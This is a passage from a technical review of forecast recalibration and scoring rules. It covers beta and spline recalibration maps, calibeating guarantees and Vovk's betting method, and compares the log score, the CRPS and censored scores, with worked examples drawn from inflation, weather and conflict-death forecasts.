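They also corrected forecasts from Bayesian predictive synthesis, a combination method that learns the biases of its component models. These forecasts were too wide, with 90% intervals containing up to 96% of outcomes. The beta filters gained 0.043 to 0.051 nats a month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, all significant at 5%. Six methods and nine currencies make 54 comparisons, so chance alone would produce two or three significant results. But these three currencies also had the PITs furthest from uniform, where the theory predicts the largest gains. Static beta maps gained less for all three. Wu and Griffin suggest that the excess width was greatest early in the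 record and then shrank, though they did not test this.

For US inflation, the combination of four models tended to predict too high, and few PITs exceeded 0.8. The PITs passed the uniformity tests after recalibration by any of the six methods. The static beta map had the largest gain, 0.032 nats a quarter, but it was not significant. The beta filters gained 0.026 alone and 0.029 with the network. The error was mainly a shift, which two parameters can describe, so there was little to gain from letting the map change over time.

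The static spline lost 0.045 nats even though it brought the PITs much closer to uniform. When a map changes over time, the pooled PITs can look flat even though the correction was wrong in different ways in different quarters. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also gives little weight to the tails, where a small error in h can lower the score substantially. The adaptive splines gained about 0.012 nats. They started from no correction, moved in small steps and shared their weight with a filter that never moves, which protected them much as shrinkage does.

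On a shorter evaluation window of 100 quarters, where the test no longer rejected the original forecasts, the static maps did harm.

| Correction, shorter window | Change for the weighted average | Change for the synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Static spline | −0.133 | −0.107 |
| Static beta | −0.068 | −0.072 |
| Spline filters | 0.007 | −0.002 |
| Beta filters | 0.015 | −0.011 |

Three of the four static losses are significant at 5%, and the fourth (−0.068) only at 10%. None of the changes from the filters is significant. A static map would produce this pattern if it kept correcting an error that had since disappeared. Estimation error could also produce it, because recalibrating a nearly calibrated forecast brings no gain to offset that error. The published averages do not distinguish between the two explanations. The network did well in the simulations, but here, with the beta map, it lost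 0.012 nats for the weighted average and 0.067 for the synthesis.

### Corrections that depend on the inputs

Regression models allow finer conditioning, because each forecast comes with its inputs x. If G(u|x) is the cumulative distribution of the PIT among cases with inputs x, then G(F(y|x)|x) is the true distribution of Y for those inputs. In practice, G must be estimated from a limited record.

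*Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) estimates it by regression, predicting from x and u whether the PIT falls at or below u. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* uses nearest neighbours, taking the PITs of the past cases with the most similar inputs and reading off the new forecast's quantiles at those levels. These quantiles form a sample from the corrected distribution, and the sample must be smoothed into a density to compute the log score.

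Both methods need many similar past cases, especially in the tails. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* therefore restricts the PIT distribution at each x to a two-parameter family similar to the beta,

G(u|x) = 1 − (1 − uᵃ)ᵇ,

and lets only a and b vary with x. All the PITs near x then help to determine the tail, although an error remains if the family has the wrong shape. In a simulation with a skewed outcome and a normal forecast of fixed width, this version had a smaller squared error than an unrestricted one for records of 25 to 100 cases. The difference was largest in the smallest records and in the upper tail.

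The paper applies the method to 24-hour forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity. The original error distribution has the same standard deviation for every storm, a ten-year average of the US National Hurricane Center's errors. Conditions around a storm can indicate when that average is a poor estimate, which matters most for the rare storms that strengthen or weaken rapidly.

### Guarantees for any sequence

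All the methods so far assume that past errors help predict future ones. Another line of research makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, and even allows an adversary to choose them. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, study forecasts with finitely many possible outcomes. Their rule replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster issued the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. On any sequence of outcomes, the corrected forecasts do almost as well in the long run as they would if each forecast value had one fixed replacement, the best that could be chosen in hindsight.

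Foster and Hart proved this for squared error and, with a small change, for the log score. As with empty histogram bins, the change is to start each average with one fictitious outcome, split equally among the possibilities. The average log score then falls short of the benchmark by at most a constant times (log t)/t after t forecasts. The log score needed its own proof because a method that meets this standard under squared error can fail it under another proper score, as Foster and Hart (2026) show with a counterexample in *Proper Calibeating*. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm that achieves the logarithmic rate for both squared error and the log score.

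The result also applies to density forecasts if we treat the bin that contains the PIT as the outcome. With two bins, the central half and the rest, the rule sets the probability of the central half to (m + ½)/(n + 1) after m of n PITs have landed there. Over n forecasts, its total gain falls short of that of the best fixed two-bin map by at most ½ log n + log 2, which is 4.1 nats for 1,000 forecasts.

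This guarantee is weak because its benchmark is the best fixed map. If winter and summer errors cancel, that map gains nothing, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 4.1 nats. The forecaster can improve the benchmark by keeping a separate count for each season. With 500 forecasts in each, the bound on the shortfall from the benchmark rises to 7.6 nats, but the best pair of maps gains about 131. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bound must grow roughly in proportion to the number of distinct labels. Density forecasts almost never repeat exactly, so the labels must be coarse, such as the season or a few classes of forecast width.

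*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) handles continuous outcomes directly. Its method divides the scale of cumulative probabilities into intervals and runs a separate calibration algorithm in each. For any bounded sequence, the corrected forecasts are calibrated in the long run and their average CRPS is no worse than the original's, both to within a chosen tolerance. The method reduced the calibration error on four datasets, for example from 0.251 to 0.052 when forecasting the number of comments on Facebook posts. But the corrected cumulative probabilities move in steps, so the forecast has no density and the log score can't be applied to it.

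Vovk (2021), in *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting*, uses the log score and lets the correction change over time. His calibration densities are 1 + ε(u − ½), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1, so they tilt the forecast down, leave it unchanged or tilt it up. A bettor divides his money equally among three accounts, one for each density. Before each outcome, he takes 1% of each account and divides the total equally among the three. The logarithm of his wealth is the total gain from recalibration.

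Money that stays with one density keeps at least 99.3% of its value through each sharing, and 1/300 of it moves to any other given account. So, for any sequence of the three densities that switches s times in n forecasts,

total gain ≥ gain of that sequence − 1.1 − 5.7s − 0.0067n.

Vovk tested the method on a forecaster who always issued N(0, 1), while the outcomes followed N(0, 1) for 1,000 periods and N(1, 1) for the next 1,000. The bettor lost 4.5 nats before the change, because two of his accounts held bets on errors that did not exist, but he finished 210 nats ahead. A perfect correction would have gained about 500 nats. These tilts are too gentle to reproduce the full shift, and steeper tilts came closer. Vovk's safer version averages over several sharing rates, including one that leaves the forecast unchanged. With four rates, its total score can never fall more than log 4, or 1.39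 nats, behind that of the original forecast.

The same bound applies if the accounts follow the winter map, the summer map and no correction. Each switch then loses 5.7 nats, and the right map gains 0.131 nats per forecast, so the bound guarantees a net gain only if the seasons last more than about 46 forecasts. If the errors change faster than that, the forecaster needs an advance sign of the change, such as the date or the shape of the forecast.

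## Whether the gain holds under other scores

The formula for the gain from recalibration applies only to the log score. Meteorologists and many other forecasters rely more on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is also strictly proper. A correction that raises the log score can make the CRPS worse, because the two scores weight occasions differently.

### Distance instead of density

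For an outcome y, the CRPS has two equivalent formulas:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at or above y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is in the units of Y, and lower is better. If the forecast puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

The two scores differ greatly when the outcome is surprising. Suppose one forecaster issues N(18, 4) for the noon temperature, another issues N(18, 16), and the thermometer reads 28. The table gives both forecasts' scores for this outcome and their expected scores on ordinary days, when N(18, 4) is the true distribution.

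| | N(18, 4) | N(18, 16) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score at 28 degrees | −14.11 | −5.43 | 8.68 nats |
| CRPS at 28 degrees | 8.87 | 7.76 | 1.11 degrees |
| Expected log score, ordinary day | −2.11 | −2.43 | 0.32 nats |
| Expected CRPS, ordinary day | 1.13 | 1.31 | 0.18 degrees |

One such surprise cancels the narrow forecaster's advantage from about 27 ordinary days under the log score, but from about six under the CRPS. The difference in CRPS between these two forecasts never exceeds 1.13 degrees, while the difference in log score grows with the square of the distance between the reading and the forecast.

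### When proper scores disagree

Strict propriety does not determine which of two wrong forecasts has the better expected score. Du gives an example in which Y follows N(0, 1), one forecaster issues N(0, σ²) and the other issues N(0, 1/σ²). With σ = 2, the expected scores are as follows.

| Score | N(0, 4) | N(0, 0.25) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.74 | −2.23 | wide |
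| 2f(y) − ∫f² (higher is better) | 0.216 | 0.149 | wide |
| f(y) / √∫f² (higher is better) | 0.475 | 0.475 | tie |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.610 | narrow |

All four scores are strictly proper. Du cautions that the example does not show that any of them is generally biased towards wide or narrow forecasts.

Du argues that evaluations should always include ignorance, whatever other scores they report. One reason is that a one-bit advantage in ignorance means that a forecaster typically gave the outcomes twice the density that her rival did. A difference in CRPS has no comparable interpretation in terms of probability. Another reason is that, unlike ignorance, the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently after a change of variable. In one of Du's examples, two forecasts of wind speed swap places under the CRPS at an observed speed of 11.5. When both are converted to forecasts of wind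 power, which depends on the cube of the speed, they swap at a power that corresponds to a speed of 11.9, so the conversion reverses their ranking for any observed speed between the two.

Du's most striking objection is that a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, even if the forecast has no density there. This happens because the CRPS changes at the rate 2F(y) − 1 as the outcome y moves, and that rate is zero at the median. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over 8–12 and 18–22 degrees, and another over 13–17 and 23–27. If the reading is 15, the first forecaster gets the better (lower) CRPS, 2.17 degrees against 2.67, although she gave that value no density and the second gave it 0.125 per degree. People often recommend the CRPS because it gives credit for near misses, but here the forecaster with the better score put no probability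 within 3 degrees of the outcome.

Such two-peaked forecasts are unusual, and the CRPS has practical advantages. It needs no density, has familiar units, and distinguishes a small miss from a large one. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, made it the main score in a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, partly because the ignorance score takes no account of distance from the outcome. Du replies that someone who knows the losses errors cause should use those losses directly instead of a general-purpose score, but concedes that forecasters can rarely specify them. When they can't, the CRPS is a reasonable stand-in for losses that rise with the size of the error.

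### Why the gain may not carry over

The effect of recalibration on the CRPS is easiest to see on the PIT scale. Substitute u = F(x) in the integral. A small step du in probability covers a distance s(u) du on the outcome scale, where s(u) = 1/f(F⁻¹(u)). The recalibrated forecast has cumulative distribution H(F(x)), so its CRPS is

∫ (H(u) − 1{u ≥ U})² s(u) du.

Let Π be the cumulative distribution of the PIT on that occasion. Averaged over the possible outcomes, recalibration lowers the CRPS by

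∫ [ (u − Π(u))² − (H(u) − Π(u))² ] s(u) du.

The expression in brackets shows whether H is closer to Π than no correction is, much as the condition for the log score does. But here s(u) weights the comparison, and doubling a forecast's standard deviation doubles s(u) everywhere, so a forecast that is twice as wide counts twice as much. The log-score gain, log h(U), does not involve the width.

This weighting does no harm if the PIT has the same distribution on every occasion. Setting H = Π then makes the second square zero, so recalibration improves both scores. The conflict arises when narrow and wide forecasts have different errors.

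The forecaster in the earlier example is too wide in one state and too narrow in another, and the first state is three times as common. The best single recalibration map for the log score multiplies the density by 1.25 in the central half of each forecast and by 0.75 outside it, which sharpens every forecast. Suppose all her forecasts are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 degree in the common state and a larger one in the rare state.

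| Standard deviation in the rare state | Log-score gain in nats | CRPS before | CRPS after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0316 | 0.495 | 0.491 |
| 1.8 | 0.0316 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.0316 | 1.197 | 1.215 |
| 10 | 0.0316 | 2.074 | 2.120 |

When the rare forecasts are more than 1.8 times as wide as the common ones, the recalibration map that is best for the log score makes the CRPS worse. This threshold is the same for any forecast shape, as long as the forecasts in both states share that shape.

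Conversely, a map fitted to the CRPS can worsen the logarithmic score. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees in the rare state, the best single map for the CRPS widens every forecast slightly, which lowers the CRPS by 0.002 degrees but worsens the logarithmic score by 0.039 nats. Separate maps for the two states improve both scores, gaining 0.131 nats and lowering the CRPS from 1.197 to 1.161 degrees. A correction that turns every forecast into the true conditional distribution Q helps under every proper score. A single map usually reduces some errors at the expense of others, and whether that is an improvement depends on the score.

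The right weighting depends on the user. A utility that pays for every degree of error has reason to give wide forecasts more weight. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes a case where this would be a mistake. Extreme rainfall is much heavier in some places than in others, but infrastructure is built for local conditions, so accuracy matters equally everywhere. Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if it gives such places equal weight, and they showed that the log score does.

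### Evidence from inflation forecasts and simulations

Wu and Griffin report both scores for their inflation forecasts. On the shorter window of 100 quarters, all six of their recalibration maps worsened the CRPS of the Bayesian predictive synthesis, which was 0.131 before recalibration, by 0.002 to 0.004. Five of the six also lowered its log score. The sixth, the spline filters with the network, raised the log score by 0.015 nats and worsened the CRPS by 0.002, but neither change was significant.

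For the weighted average of the models on the full window, the static spline instead worsened the log score by 0.045 nats and improved the CRPS by 0.003. Again, neither change was significant. Errors in the tails could explain why the two scores disagree, because they affect the log score much more than the CRPS.

The scores conflict most clearly in the simulations. When the forecasts were too narrow, the beta filters with the network improved the log score by 0.008 nats per period but worsened the CRPS by 0.003, from 0.431. Both changes were significant at 1%. Wu and Griffin do not explain this result. Perhaps wider tails helped under the log score, while chance movements of the filters did more harm under the CRPS.

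Gains can also appear mainly in the interval score. For a 95% interval, this score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. For the weighted average on the full window, the beta filters improved the interval score by 0.125, or about 9%, and the improvement was significant at the 1% level. The same filters left the CRPS unchanged to three decimals, and their log-score gain of 0.026 was not significant. It therefore makes sense to check recalibrated forecasts under the score that matters for their use.

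### Rare surprises

Critics of the log score object that a few surprising outcomes can decide a comparison. Machete and Moroz (2012), in *Initial Distribution Spread*, call this a common objection. They also cite Gneiting and Raftery's finding that fitting a model by the log score gives wider forecasts than fitting it by other proper scores. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Du quotes, complained that under the log score it is "an unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to something that is merely very improbable.

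Defenders of the ignorance score accept the description and consider the penalty fair. Roulston and Smith argued that a forecaster who gives an improbable event zero probability is calling it impossible, and should instead give it a small probability that reflects the uncertainty in the forecast. Du adds that in insurance, a probability of zero would imply free cover. On this view, an infinite loss is appropriate because a bettor who stakes nothing on the outcome that occurs also loses everything.

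Bröcker and Smith treat unexpectedly wide fitted forecasts as a symptom of some very bad forecasts in the record. Their remedy is to blend the model's density ρ with the long-run density c of the outcome:

f(y) = α ρ(y) + (1 − α) c(y).

With α = 0.95, the forecaster never scores more than log 20, or 3.00 nats, below someone who always issues the long-run density. In return, she gives up at most 0.051 nats on any forecast compared with issuing ρ. Machete and Moroz choose α together with the amount of smoothing by minimizing average ignorance. Without the blend, they would have to smooth every forecast too much to allow for a few outcomes far from the model's predictions.

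A floor of this kind is better than a cap on the score because it changes only the forecast, whereas a cap makes the log score improper, as the influenza contest's cutoff at −10 did. The remaining disagreement is about values. Someone who does not care whether a rare event had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million will find the log score too sensitive.

The objection applies less to the gain from recalibration than to the score itself. At 28 degrees, N(18, 4) scores −14.11, but recalibration changes that score only by log h(U). If h lies between 0.2 and 2 everywhere, the change is at most 1.61 nats for any outcome. If h is a beta density, the change can be arbitrarily large.

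### Scores for one region

A risk manager may care only about large losses, and a central bank mainly about high inflation. But counting the log score only when the outcome falls in the region of interest makes the score improper. Suppose only outcomes above 4% count, and an analyst believes that inflation will exceed 4% with probability 0.1. If she moves all her probability above 4% without changing the shape of her density there, her density in that region rises tenfold. Her expected score rises by 0.1 log 10, or 0.23 nats, even though her forecast now gives probability 1 to an event she thinks unlikely. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, point out that such weighted scores favour forecasts with more probability in the region, which biases tests of accuracy.

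They propose two alternatives. The conditional likelihood score divides the density in the region by the region's total forecast probability. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but forecasters who give the region probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 then tie if their densities have the same shape there. The censored likelihood score keeps the total probability. For a region A, it is

log f(y) if y is in A, and log(1 − F(A)) otherwise,

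where F(A) is the forecast probability of A. It treats all outcomes outside the region as one event. The expected shortfall of a wrong forecast is the KL divergence between the two distributions after this merging, so it is zero only if the forecast is right throughout A. If the analyst reports 0.5 instead of 0.1, she now loses 0.37 nats on average.

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend this idea to other strictly proper scores by merging the outcomes outside the region before applying the score. In their example, a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, while Pam believes they are two, one and three. Under the ordinary log score Pam is ahead by 0.20 nats, because she is right about the blue balls. Once orange and blue count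 as a single event, Jim is ahead by 0.07 nats, because he is right about the chance of winning.

The same method gives a censored CRPS. If the region is everything above or below a threshold, the censored CRPS equals the threshold-weighted CRPS, which integrates the squared difference only over the region. For a region in the middle, the threshold-weighted CRPS still depends on how the forecaster divides the probability outside the region between the two sides.

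Recalibration can raise the ordinary log score and still make forecasts worse in the region the user cares about. If that region is everything above a threshold c, and v = F(c), the gain in the censored log score is log h(U) for outcomes above c and log(H(v)/v) for the rest. In Wu and Griffin's full inflation record, the static beta map had the largest gain in log score, 0.032 nats. Its censored score improved by 0.044 in the lower tail but fell by 0.018 in the upper tail. The upper-tail loss was not significant, but a central bank worried about high inflation would want to look at it before adopting the map.

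### Forecasts issued as samples or bins

Many forecasters issue a set of simulated values instead of a density. The CRPS can be computed directly from these values, because its second formula uses only averages of distances. The log score requires estimating a density first, and the result depends on the method. Suppose three model runs give 17, 18 and 19 degrees and the reading is 21. Placing a normal curve with standard deviation 0.5 on each run gives a log score of −9.32, while a standard deviation of 1 gives −3.94. The CRPS, which requires no smoothing, is 2.56 degrees.

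Hegre and colleagues faced this problem in the conflict contest. Teams submitted between 15 and 1,000 samples for the number of deaths in each country and month, and 87% of the recorded values were zero. The organizers rejected kernel smoothing as unstable, especially with so many zeros. To compute ignorance, they instead converted each forecast to 1,000 samples, sorted these into 11 bins from 0 to over 1,000 deaths, and added one sample to each bin. A bin that a team left empty therefore has probability 1/1,011, so ignorance cannot exceed 9.98 bits.

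The log score remains proper for the bin probabilities, although the organizers say that binning makes it improper. The influenza contest's version, which also counted neighbouring bins, was not proper. The small incentive to misreport comes from the added samples. A forecaster who gives one bin a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.01 does best by submitting about 909 samples in the first bin and 9 in each of the others.

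The conversion to 1,000 samples can matter more. For a forecast with the six samples 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4, the organizers report an ignorance of 2.46 bits if 10 people die. Repeating each sample equally often would have given 9.98 bits, because none of the six lies in the bin for 6 to 10 deaths.

The contest's benchmark forecasts show how far the two scores can diverge on such data. The table gives country-level averages for 2018 to 2023. Lower is better for both.

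| Benchmark forecast | CRPS in deaths | Ignorance in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| Last observed month, with some spread | 158.16 | 1.14 |
| Values from the country's past 12 months | 49.36 | 0.65 |
| Random values from any country over 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 |

Repeating the last observed month scores better than always forecasting zero under the log score, but far worse under the CRPS. The whole CRPS gap comes from 2023, when the last-month forecast scored 679 and the zero forecast 54. Over the other five years, the last-month forecast had the better CRPS, 54.0 against 57.5. The CRPS was more sensitive to extreme cases here because it measures errors in number of deaths and has no upper limit, although critics usually make this complaint about the log score.
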